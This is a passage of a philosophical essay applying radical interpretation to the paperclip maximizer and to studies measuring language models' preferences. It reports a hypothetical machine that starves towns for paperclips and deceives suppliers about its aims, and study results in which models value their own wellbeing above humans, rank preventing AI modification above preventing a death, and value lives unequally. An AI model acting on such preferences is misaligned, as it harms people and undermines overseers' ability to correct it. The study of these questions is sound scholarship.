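If the machine carries on, an interpreter who still thinks it means well has to change another part of her account. She could say that it learns badly and that the hungry towns haven't affected its confidence. But it learns well about steel prices, suppliers and mines, so the defect would have to affect only this one subject. Or she could say that it learns normally but started with a rigged prior, an initial opinion too extreme for the evidence to overcome. To have odds of 9 to 1 after the ten observations, the machine must have started at 531,441 to 1. Ten more such observations would raise the required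 starting odds to more than 31 billion to 1.

She could also adjust the stakes. At odds of 1 to 6,561, the machine should still build another factory if the good it might do is more than 6,561 times as great as the harm. This lets her keep her account of how the machine learns and what odds it started with, but it changes her account of what the machine wants. A being that treats hunger in one town after another as trivial next to a remote chance of an enormous benefit does not have an ordinary concern for human welfare.

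Another way out is to say that the machine has its own idea of welfare, and thinks that living well consists in having paperclips nearby. The forum post *A testable approach to AI value alignment* gives a reason to reject this by distinguishing "make paperclips", which leaves nothing to discover about what counts as success, from the many goals that describe properties whose details an agent has to find out. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine can have any final goal, but the thesis does not imply that a rational machine can believe whatever it likes about what its goal describes. If no fact about hunger, illness or misery bears on how the machine applies a word, we have little reason to translate that word as "welfare".

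If two machines both go on making paperclips whatever happens to people, the test makes it easier to ascribe the bizarre goal to the more intelligent one, which is awkward for the objector. A machine that knew little about people could easily be wrong about what helps them, but the better a machine is at learning, the harder it is to believe that it has overlooked the hungry towns.

### Good ends or good beliefs

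Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should take the machine to be right both about the world and about what to want, but here she can't do both. If she takes it to want paperclips, its beliefs can all be sensible. To interpret it as wanting human welfare, she has to ascribe a false belief, such as that making paperclips promotes human welfare, and suppose that the machine keeps this belief whatever it learns.

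Ascribing one false belief to the machine also requires the interpreter to ascribe others. Suppose the machine replaces workers with robots because it has noticed that they are too weak from hunger to come in. It uses their hunger in planning production, so the interpreter can't say that it is unaware of it. She has to say that it thinks hunger is good for them, or that it expects paperclips to make up for the hunger later, and she will need further false beliefs to defend either ascription.

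Davidson's account does not clearly rule out the desire for paperclips, even though the machine is no lover of the good by our standards. He thought we understand others best when we interpret them "in a way that optimizes agreement", a phrase quoted in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019). A machine that wants paperclips can agree with us about steel, hunger, prices and what follows from what, while disagreeing about what all this is for. The well-meaning machine shares our goal but disagrees with us about more and more facts. Davidson's argument that too much error leaves nothing to be wrong about is therefore a bigger problem for the well-meaning machine than for the one that wants paperclips.

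Davidson's interpreter would also listen to what the machine says. It may tell a mine owner that it hopes to feed the town. But if it says this only to people with steel to sell, and says something else when that works better, she will conclude that it doesn't hold the sentence true.

On Elliott's reading of Lewis, the principle of fit comes first, and the principles of humanity mainly break ties. Fit excludes the interpretation on which the machine wants human welfare but learns badly, because the machine doesn't respond to evidence as a well-meaning learner would. But fit doesn't exclude the interpretation on which the machine wants human welfare and is completely certain that it rises in exact proportion to the number of paperclips. No evidence can lower a probability of 1, so this machine will make the same choices, whatever it sees, as one that wants paperclips for their own sake. The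 two interpretations fit equally well, so the interpreter has to use the principles of humanity to choose between them.

These principles count against both readings, since the first includes a strange basic desire and the second a strange initial opinion. As with the man who carried a saucer of mud, the desire seems less strange than the opinion. The first reading is also preferable here because, on the second, welfare goes up exactly when the number of paperclips does in every situation the machine thinks possible, so its supposed concern for people never affects what it does.

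On Lewis's 1974 account, humanity would do more than break ties, because an interpreter can ascribe a better desire even if it leaves some behaviour unexplained. She might still ascribe a better desire to the machine if it built one more factory after the third observation. But that desire doesn't explain any further factories either, and at some point too much behaviour is unexplained to justify ascribing it.

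Dennett's interpreter starts by ascribing desires that fit a system's biological needs. The machine has no biological needs, and the obvious replacement is the purpose the company built it for, which is making paperclips. So an interpreter who takes Dennett's intentional stance has no reason to avoid ascribing a desire for paperclips, even as a first guess, and this ascription predicts the machine's behaviour well. Saying that the machine wants welfare and is certain that paperclips produce it gives the same predictions but takes more words.

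Williams's account helps the objection most, because it favours interpretations on which an agent's desires, as well as its beliefs, are reasonable. But the machine has an unreasonable desire on one reading and an unreasonable certainty on the other, and Williams gives no scale for comparing them. Under his theory, an agent's desires should also make sense of its intentions given reasonable beliefs, but the machine's intentions to buy mines and clear farmland make sense only given the desire for paperclips or the unreasonable certainty. So his theory doesn't clearly favour the benign reading, even if what is rational for people is rational for machines.

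### Does the machine want anything?

An objector who can't find a better desire to ascribe may say that the machine has none. Davidson's threshold principle allows this in general, since a creature has no attitudes if no interpretation makes it reasonable enough. But on the paperclip reading, this machine is reasonable about everything except its final goal. We don't need to ascribe desires to a river to predict where its mud will go, but if we stopped ascribing them to the machine, we would lose a useful way to predict its behavior. Someone who thinks it wants paperclips can predict that it will look for another mine when the first floods, without knowing anything about its program.

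Predictive success may not be enough for a system to have beliefs and desires, however. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, which requires only that a system be interpretable, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds a further condition. Some pure versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. A supplemented version could require the system's inner states to interact in the right way, which would exclude thermometers but probably not a machine that stores what it learns, compares plans and drops the ones that fail. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that interpretationism would allow a range of artificial systems to have beliefs and desires.

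Lewis's theory gives a similar result. As Elliott explains it, if no state plays the role of a desire exactly, the word "desire" applies to whatever comes closest, provided it comes close enough. The state that keeps the machine making paperclips combines with information to cause actions, and it stays the same when the machine's plans change. Lewis did not say how close is close enough, but it is hard to see why such a state should fail to count as a desire just because it is directed at paperclips.

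A stronger reason to deny that the machine has desires is that it may not feel anything. If desires are partly feelings, as Smithies and Weiss think, and if machines cannot be conscious, then no machine wants anything. *AI Wellbeing* accepts this inference but points out that most theories of desire do not require consciousness. Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, gives feelings a role within interpretationism. To explain how we can compare the strength of different people's desires, he adds the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experiences to the basic facts that determine the correct interpretation. If the machine feels nothing, there may be no answer to whether it wants paperclips more than Nora wants a long life, though it could still want them more than it wants anything else.

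An argument from feeling also doesn't show that bizarre goals are special. If the machine lacks desires because it is unconscious, then an unconscious machine that worked to cure malaria would lack them too.

### One machine or one of a kind

On Lewis's later view, we interpret an agent as a member of a kind, but the company's machine may not belong to one. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* make an exception for a unique being, so a one-off machine that does everything for the sake of paperclips would want paperclips.

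But it isn't clear that the machine is unique in the relevant sense. Schwitzgebel, in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), lists Lewis's four considerations for choosing the population that determines whether someone is in pain. The population might be us, since "pain" is our word. It should include the individual, he should not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind such as a species. Ordinary people in pain meet all four conditions. A Martian whose pain works normally for Martians meets all but the first, which is enough to count as being in pain. The machine belongs to a population containing only itself and is not exceptional there, but one machine is hardly a natural kind.

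We could enlarge the population by including machines that the same design might have produced. Lewis did something like this for people, counting similar people in nearby possible worlds as part of the same kind. Suppose that in most of these possible machines, the state that makes ours build factories would have made them stop once people went hungry. Our machine might then count as wanting human welfare, with a defect in how that desire works. The same would be true if the company had made 10,000 copies and the other 9,999 ran hospitals and farms sensibly.

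In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott shows why large populations cause trouble here. He imagines six mice whose brains have five neurons each, of type *a* or type *b*. The number of *a* neurons falls from five in the first mouse to none in the last. Mice with mostly *a* neurons behave one way and the rest another, so it seems natural to assign one mental state to the first three mice and a different one to the last three. But a mental state's usual role allows for exceptions. If each state may have one exception, we can swap any mouse from the first group with any from the second, and the new grouping fits just as well. Every mouse is therefore in the first state under one acceptable scheme and in the second under another.

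With thousands or billions of individuals, swapping two of them makes almost no difference to what is typical, so an interpreter could always count our machine as a rare exception among those that want human welfare. Elliott doubts that we should solve this by choosing the scheme with the fewest exceptions. He takes more seriously the idea of grouping individuals by more natural physical states, which might help with machines. If an engineer found that the part of our machine that ranks outcomes stored different instructions from the same part in its copies, it would be artificial to say that they were all in the same state.

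Schwitzgebel's title refers to the objection that Karl's desires should not depend on other people, which applies to machines too. If the company scrapped the 9,999 well-behaved copies, our machine might stop wanting human welfare and start wanting paperclips, without any change inside it. Including possible machines in the population makes this less likely, because they would still count after the actual copies were scrapped.

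### Intelligence and reconsidering goals

Bostrom anticipated the complaint that a rational being would not want paperclips. His thesis is about intelligence, by which he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers use "rationality" for something more demanding, and he takes no stand on whether a fully rational agent could have bizarre preferences. His example is Parfit's hedonist, whose indifference to pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational but doesn't stop him from planning very well. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a very intelligent machine might lack the ability to understand them fully.

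This answers the claim that intelligence brings good values with it. It doesn't fully answer the objection from charity, which is about what it takes to have a goal at all. An interpretationist can agree that intelligence is only skill with means and still say that an interpreter needs to find some good sense in an agent's ends. Bostrom describes the hedonist as already having his odd preference, but the interpretationist questions whether he has it.

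Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection to Bostrom's definition of intelligence. They consider an argument that superintelligent machines threaten humanity. Its first premise is that such machines are a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and its second is that they could have any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. It would have to mean general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, in the first premise, and instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, in the second.

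Müller and Cannon think the argument still fails if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. People can reconsider their goals, so a being with far more general intelligence should be able to do so too. Even someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see that this was not worthwhile. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be unable to reconsider its goals, but they doubt that it would be dangerous in the same way. Chess and Go programs, for example, play far better than people do but have no information about the world beyond the board.

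Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can reconsider its goal without changing it. Suppose it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström suggests that people change their goals more easily because they are confused about what they ultimately want. A simpler explanation is that people want many things for their own sake and can use some of these desires to criticise others, which a machine with a single basic desire cannot do.

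The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Häggström is interpreting the machine here, using what it does later to revise his account of what it wanted all along. An interpretationist would do the same, though she could say more simply that the machine wanted to do something worthwhile and at first mistook making paperclips for that.

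A machine may have wanted paperclips even if it later stops making them. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that meets a more powerful machine, which wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the maximizer's code. The more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer does. The maximizer agrees because changing its goal is the best way to get paperclips. An interpreter therefore has to find out why a machine gave up its goal before she can say what the original goal was.

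Oxford University Press (2015) published a related argument on its blog that the search for knowledge might lead superintelligent machines to share the same values, as they should if Kant was right about reason. On this argument, every rational agent wants knowledge because it helps with any goal. Like Müller and Cannon's argument, this is about how a machine's goals might change, whereas charity is about which goals it has to begin with, so either objection could succeed if the other failed.

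### Steering without wanting

Bostrom's second reply meets the objection from charity more directly. He considers whether his thesis depends on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, and gives three reasons why it might not. An agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. A very intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build a powerful system that has nothing much like human beliefs and desires but could still pursue any given goal. If such a system is possible, it could keep making paperclips even if the interpreter refuses to say that it wants them.

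Something must still make it true that the system pursues paperclips. Bostrom himself says that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may have to be integrated with how it makes decisions. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, gives an informal definition that doesn't mention desire. An agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals. (This is the Armstrong who later wrote with Mindermann about irrational agents.)

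With this definition, Armstrong defends a restricted version of the thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with nearly any other goal.

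Armstrong mainly argues that anyone who denies this must accept very strong claims. If no efficient machine could have a certain goal, then a society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and huge resources, and no course of training or evolution could produce one. He finds this incredible. He also thinks a denier must say that nobody could build an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, because a simpler machine with any goal could use one to find the action that would best achieve that goal.

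Another of Armstrong's constructions clearly separates pursuing a goal from wanting it. Someone with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything, and we could build a single machine that contains both the gunman and the victim. One part measures progress and threatens to erase the other, which cares only about its own survival. If the first part counts paperclips, the whole machine will make paperclips as efficiently as it can. A charitable interpreter could say that the working part wants only to survive, which is an ordinary desire. She would avoid ascribing a bizarre desire to that part, but the machine would be just as dangerous as one that wanted paperclips.

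An objector who relies on charity can accept all of these constructions. They show that machines could reliably bring about paperclips, and she denies only that doing so amounts to wanting them. Armstrong responds to the complaint that the orthogonality thesis is too obvious to need defending by pointing out that people often argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. The objection from charity doesn't support their view, because it doesn't imply that the machine will behave well.

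### Is the disagreement only about a word?

If both sides expect the same factories and the same hungry towns, they may seem to disagree only about the word "want". We can check by replacing it with "steer towards", meaning to reliably bring something about. Both sides can agree that the company's machine steers towards paperclips. That is nearly all that matters to someone deciding whether to build it, and Bostrom says he is interested in what different kinds of systems would do.

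Some disagreements remain after the change. Whether the machine wants paperclips or wants welfare and learns normally is more than a question about words, because a machine of the second kind would stop when it learned about the towns. We could save the towns by giving it better evidence, which wouldn't work if it wanted paperclips. Whether it has desires at all may also matter. If an agent's life goes well when it gets what it wants, then a machine with desires may have interests that a machine without them lacks.

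The disagreement is closer to being verbal when two readings fit equally well, as when the machine either wants paperclips or is certain that welfare depends on them. Elliott explains that Lewis thought of the contents of beliefs and desires as labels, like the numbers we give to temperatures. We use those numbers because the relations between them match the relations between temperatures, and another scale would do as well. But Lewis also thought that beliefs and desires were real inner states that cause what people do. Changing the label on the machine's state does not change the state or make it any less dangerous.

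We still need some interpretation to say what the machine is steering towards. It makes paperclips from every starting position, but it also produces scrap metal and waste heat. We can test whether it is steering towards heat by offering it a cooler way to make paperclips and seeing whether it accepts. No such test can show whether it is steering towards all paperclips or only those that someone could detect, so we have to prefer the simpler description. But when we speak of steering instead of wanting, we no longer have to assume that the outcome is good, which is the part of charity the objection depends on.

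### Four claims about paperclips

Arguments about the paperclip maximizer often switch between four claims. The weakest is that every utility function is coherent. This is mathematically true even of functions that depend on things no agent could detect.

A second claim is that every utility function could represent someone's preferences. Charity and the limits on gerrymandered contents both bear on this claim. The bubble puzzle makes it doubtful for utility functions that differ only over things an agent could never detect. The desire for paperclips does not have this problem, because an interpreter can find evidence for it that more ordinary readings explain badly, as she does when the machine keeps building after ten observations.

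A third claim is that a system could pursue any outcome. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports it by imagining an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. This shows that planning for paperclips takes no unusual kind of intelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone could want them for their own sake, because in the story we want the money. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a strong form of the thesis, which says that a given goal makes an agent harder to create only to the extent that the goal is hard to compute with. A machine cannot act on differences it has no way to detect, so "any outcome" needs some qualification even in the strong form.

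The last claim is that machines with bizarre goals are likely, and none of the other three implies it. Bostrom says in a note that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might not be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the word "orthogonality" for hiding this, since readers may take it to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) cautiously concludes from the thesis that making a machine very good at reaching its goals does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. That is a reason not to be too confident about a machine before anyone has used it, but it doesn't show how probable any particular goal is.

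*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values completely. Animals' perception and learning evolved to help them survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. That is a good reason not to expect an animal that cares only about paperclips. Bostrom would agree, since he expected even aliens to have recognisable motives if they had evolved. Whether to expect such a machine depends on how people make it. A company that designs its machine around a count of paperclips is more likely to get a paperclip maximizer than one that trains a machine on a wide range of human activities. The second company may not get exactly what it wanted either.

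## What language models can be said to want

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast range of human writing. They then adjust them again so that it gives answers people rate highly. Developers don't write a goal into the model at either step, such as maximising the number of one kind of thing, so an interpreter has to work out what the model wants, if it wants anything.

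An interpreter can do much more with a language model than with a person. She can ask it the same question a thousand times, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If she has the weights, she can also read and change its internal states. Lewis only imagined knowing this much about Karl, the person to be interpreted in his thought experiment.

### From computation to belief and desire

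Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this task with earlier versions of radical interpretation. Davidson started from behaviour and Lewis from all the physical facts. Chalmers proposes to start from the computational facts, which are the network's structure and weights, its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text), its inputs and outputs, and its history. He adds facts about the environment where they matter. His interpreter can therefore use internal mechanisms, which Davidson's could not, but can ignore the physics of the chips.

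Chalmers wants to find whole attitudes, not just concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know it is representing a war, we still need to know whether it expects the war or aims to bring it about. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running list of a system's attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

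Researchers have made more progress with beliefs than with goals. In one experiment, they trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules. They then trained a probe, a small program that takes the model's activations as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to suit that board.

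The researchers who trained the probe to read the board position from the model's activations had to know the actual position. There is no comparable way to check a goal, because anyone who labelled examples with the model's goals would already have had to interpret the model. Chalmers notes that, for this reason, probing does not obviously extend to goals. He is also cautious about a unit that researchers found to be active when the model Claude flatters people. A person can be a flatterer without aiming to flatter, so the unit may correspond to a trait rather than a goal.

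Chalmers thinks that part of having beliefs and desires is probably doing what you believe will bring about what you desire. Beyond that, he allows that the psychology of AI systems may be very different from ours. He also uses "goal" in a weak sense in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. In this sense, a model could have a bizarre goal as easily as an ordinary one. Charity matters only if we also ask whether the model wants things the way people do.

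### The case for desires

This case is easiest to make for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. *AI Wellbeing* describes a group of them in a simulated town called Smallville. Researchers gave one agent the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, these conversations would have had little in common. The goal was a sentence in the agent's description, so an interpreter could replace that sentence and see whether the agent planned something else.

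Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They don't see it as an objection that models act mainly by producing text, since we would readily ascribe desires to a person who could only produce text. They also think coding agents are natural candidates for having desires. These agents divide a large job into parts, write code in many files, run tests, and change their plans when something fails.

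Users set these agents' goals, which suggests that any desires the agents have to achieve them are not basic. The agents could still have those desires, just as an employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it. If a coding agent stops as soon as the user cancels the job, it wanted the program to work only because the user did. Its basic desire, if it has one, would be something like a desire to do what users ask.

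Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires. A slight change in a question can change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They consider two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess with one user has no interest in the poetry the model is writing for another. Alternatively, one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour, and a model that contradicts itself may be lying.

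Both replies have problems. All copies of a model share the same weights, so on Lewis's later view we should interpret them as members of a kind, like his calculators. Strange behaviour in one conversation would then not be enough to give that copy a strange desire. Ascribing a desire to please users is charitable, but that desire can explain any answer if the interpreter may always suppose the model expected the user to like it. She needs to look for cases where the model can tell what would please the user and does something else.

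According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald allow that text can have meaning without a speaker, as a photocopy does, but argue that some of what models write could be meaningful only if the models were speakers. An interpretationist can accept that models are speakers if this makes the best sense of their behaviour as a whole, even if no one has found a separate inner state for each intention.

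### The case against

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models answer questions at all. They begin with a woman called Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. The people around her can see that it is a cricket bat and think she has said something true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement is false, because she meant the animal. They conclude that a speaker's intentions help to determine what her words mean. They extend this to all language, since any string of marks could mean something else in another possible language.

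They then argue that models lack the necessary intentions. A model turns text into numerical codes, and "bat" gets the same code whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next one. Its outputs have only "ersatz meaning", like a sentence that an ant accidentally traces in the sand and a passer-by reads as if someone had written it.

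If they are right, a model that outputs "I would save the child" has not said that it would save the child, so we can't treat the output as a report of what it wants. The only intention their view allows the model to have would be about as remote from human concerns as a desire for paperclips.

The point about codes is weak, because "bat" has a single code only when it enters the network. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates a word's representation using the words before it, so a model's later states for "bat" can differ depending on whether the previous sentence was about caves or cricket. The point about training is not decisive either, because natural selection favoured ancestors who had many descendants, but people want many other things. Similarly, the Othello model was trained only to predict moves, but it also developed states that tracked the board.

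Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. If everyone who wrote the training text had used the same sentences with completely different meanings, the statistics would have been the same, so the model would have had the same weights and outputs. The weights alone therefore don't determine what the outputs mean. This argument is less of a problem for Chalmers, who includes facts about the environment, or for an agent whose words have effects outside the conversation. When a coding agent writes that it will delete a file and then deletes it, the interpreter can use the deletion as evidence, as well as the statistics of text. But the argument is a good reason not to rely on a model's statements about its own preferences when nothing else depends on them.

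### Five hundred outcomes and a utility function

The best-known attempt to measure models' preferences relies mainly on answers of this kind. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

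They then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Their method treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. For example, if less poverty has an average of 1, a kayak has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose less poverty Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. If some choice of averages and variances predicts the answers well, the preferences are largely coherent.

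Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes. Larger models' preferences among gambles also fit expected utility theory more closely. Mazeika and colleagues asked some open-ended questions too, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

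To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many people in one group had the same utility for a model as one person in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers say the same model may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

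These exchange rates depend heavily on how strongly the model responds to numbers. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (b for Japan − b for the United States)/a. If the two values of b differ by 1.15, the rate is 10 to 1 with a slope of 0.5 and 100 to 1 with a slope of 0.25. A model that hardly distinguished 10 deaths from 100 would therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it favoured one country only slightly. So the figure of ten American lives may partly reflect insensitivity to number, which is also common in people.

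### When the order, wording or task changes

When two options were close in value, some models chose "A" whichever option had that label. GPT-4o did this with $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always picking "A" is a way for a model to express indifference when it has to choose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, on which an option's utility must not depend on its label and an unbiased model that is indifferent should give each label half the probability. By that standard, GPT-4o is biased towards "A". The two descriptions are compatible, because a bias towards one letter would show most clearly when a model had little preference between the options.

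Mazeika and colleagues also asked their questions in seven languages, with different wordings and labels, and after long stretches of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue that these were the wrong things to vary. They repeated a smaller version of the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a video script or a Reddit post.

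The broad order of the outcomes was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. But 60.8% of the outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of tasks. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing modification of an AI above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. When writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings it did so for none.

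In a separate experiment, the models compared countries on qualities such as culture and beauty. In about a fifth of trials, their answers were inconsistent when the order of the options changed. For one version of Llama, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), and rewording the question did in 3 of 30 (10%). Rewording alone therefore seems to be a smaller problem than earlier critics of questionnaires feared, at least for this model.

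Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. We can't compare this figure directly with the ten American lives, because Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's, which gives enormous ratios when the second utility is close to zero. They also compared the largest of five results with the smallest, and random variation alone would make those differ. The changes in rank are better evidence of instability.

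In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask whether a single ranking with some noise could explain a language model's choices. They tested seven models that anyone can download. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose an athlete over an executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all the models and tasks, the inconsistencies were too large for one noisy ranking to explain, and they remained when the wording and order stayed the same.

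Their test assumes that every option is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, so their method can explain some of these inconsistencies. But it can't explain circular preferences like GPT-OSS's, because under that method the option with the higher average should always win more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer comes from one of several coherent rankings. Suppose a model uses each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This is less permissive than dividing Maurice's outcomes without limit. Any single ranking supports at most two of these three choices, so their frequencies can't add up to more than 2. A model that made all three choices every time would still count as incoherent.

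On the question of whom to kill, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. It was 2.57 for a set of answers from many people. Extra rankings on moral questions may be a sign of unsettled preferences rather than several sets of values. The same method found the equivalent of 4.86 rankings when OLMo 3 7B judged which of two American cities had more people. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the extra rankings there look like unsettled beliefs.

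### Four readings of a repugnant ranking

Suppose a model's answers consistently imply that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones. As with the losing chess player, we can't tell from the answers alone how much of this pattern to attribute to the model's goals and how much to the way it turns goals into choices. An interpreter has at least four options.

She could take the answers at face value and say that the model cares more about Japanese people. This preference is easy to describe and has no odd exceptions, so eligibility doesn't count against it. Charity does, if it requires an agent to love the good. It is less clear whether humanity does. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models get many of their values from their training text, and we can understand how someone brought up on writing that treated lives unequally might come to do the same.

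She could say that the model has misunderstood the question. The prompt describes the options as "observations" and asks about the state of the world they imply, so a model might compare them as pieces of news. It could then prefer to learn that doctors had saved one person in a poor country rather than ten in a rich one, because this suggests that the poor country's hospitals are improving. This would be a legitimate preference between propositions in Jeffrey's theory, but it would not show that the model valued the lives unequally. This explanation works better for Pakistan, which GPT-4o also ranked above the United States, than for Japan.

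The model could also be playing a role. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence of this themselves. They told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each. The correlation between the results for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, but between those for Sanders and Donald Trump it was only 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different preferences, so a well-fitting utility function need not describe what the model itself wants. Even without instructions to play anyone, a model may imitate a helpful assistant or the author of a Reddit post.

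Finally, the interpreter could say that the model has no preference between the two groups but still wants other things. Chalmers suggests treating a model's unstable opinions as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which someone has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context. A model might similarly be in between wanting and not wanting to save more Japanese people.

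Charity is a reason to prefer the last three readings to the first, but it doesn't settle which of the three is right. The role reading is the most favourable to the model, since it makes the model's answers reasonable without ascribing a false belief or a bad desire to it. But an interpreter who always chose that reading could excuse any answer, so she would do better to compare what the readings predict.

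| Reading | If we make the question clearer | If we change the role or task | If the model controls real help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares more about Japanese people | The ranking stays | The ranking stays | It favours Japanese people |
| It misunderstands the question | The ranking goes | The ranking stays while the question is unclear | It treats both groups alike |
| It is playing a role | The ranking stays in that role | The ranking changes to suit the role | What it does depends on the role |
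| It has no preference | The answers may change | The answers vary with no clear purpose | It shows no steady favouritism |

### Evidence beyond the questionnaire

Trhlik and colleagues provide evidence against taking detailed rankings at face value, but they say their experiments don't distinguish between the other readings. A model that writes a Reddit post may be expressing what it expects Reddit users to think, or the task may change what it prefers. One could test this by asking the model what typical readers would choose and checking whether its own choices change whenever its prediction does.

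Asking about paintings and fires is better than asking the model to choose between two letters, but the model still only names a painting. An interpreter would learn more by letting an agent plan flood relief in a simulation that gave it no reason to think the task was about fairness. If it cared more about Japanese people, it should look for ways to help them first, even if, for example, this used up fuel it needed for other rescues. She could also let it choose between reaching Japanese victims faster and reaching a larger group of Americans faster. If it saved as many people as it could, the questionnaire would be poor evidence of what it wanted.

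Evidence from a model's activations could also help. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict utilities from activations, and in larger models the probes predicted the models' answers nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those answers. They conclude that these models contain representations of utility. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use as a goal. A model might represent how good most writers would consider an outcome, and this would predict its answers just as well.

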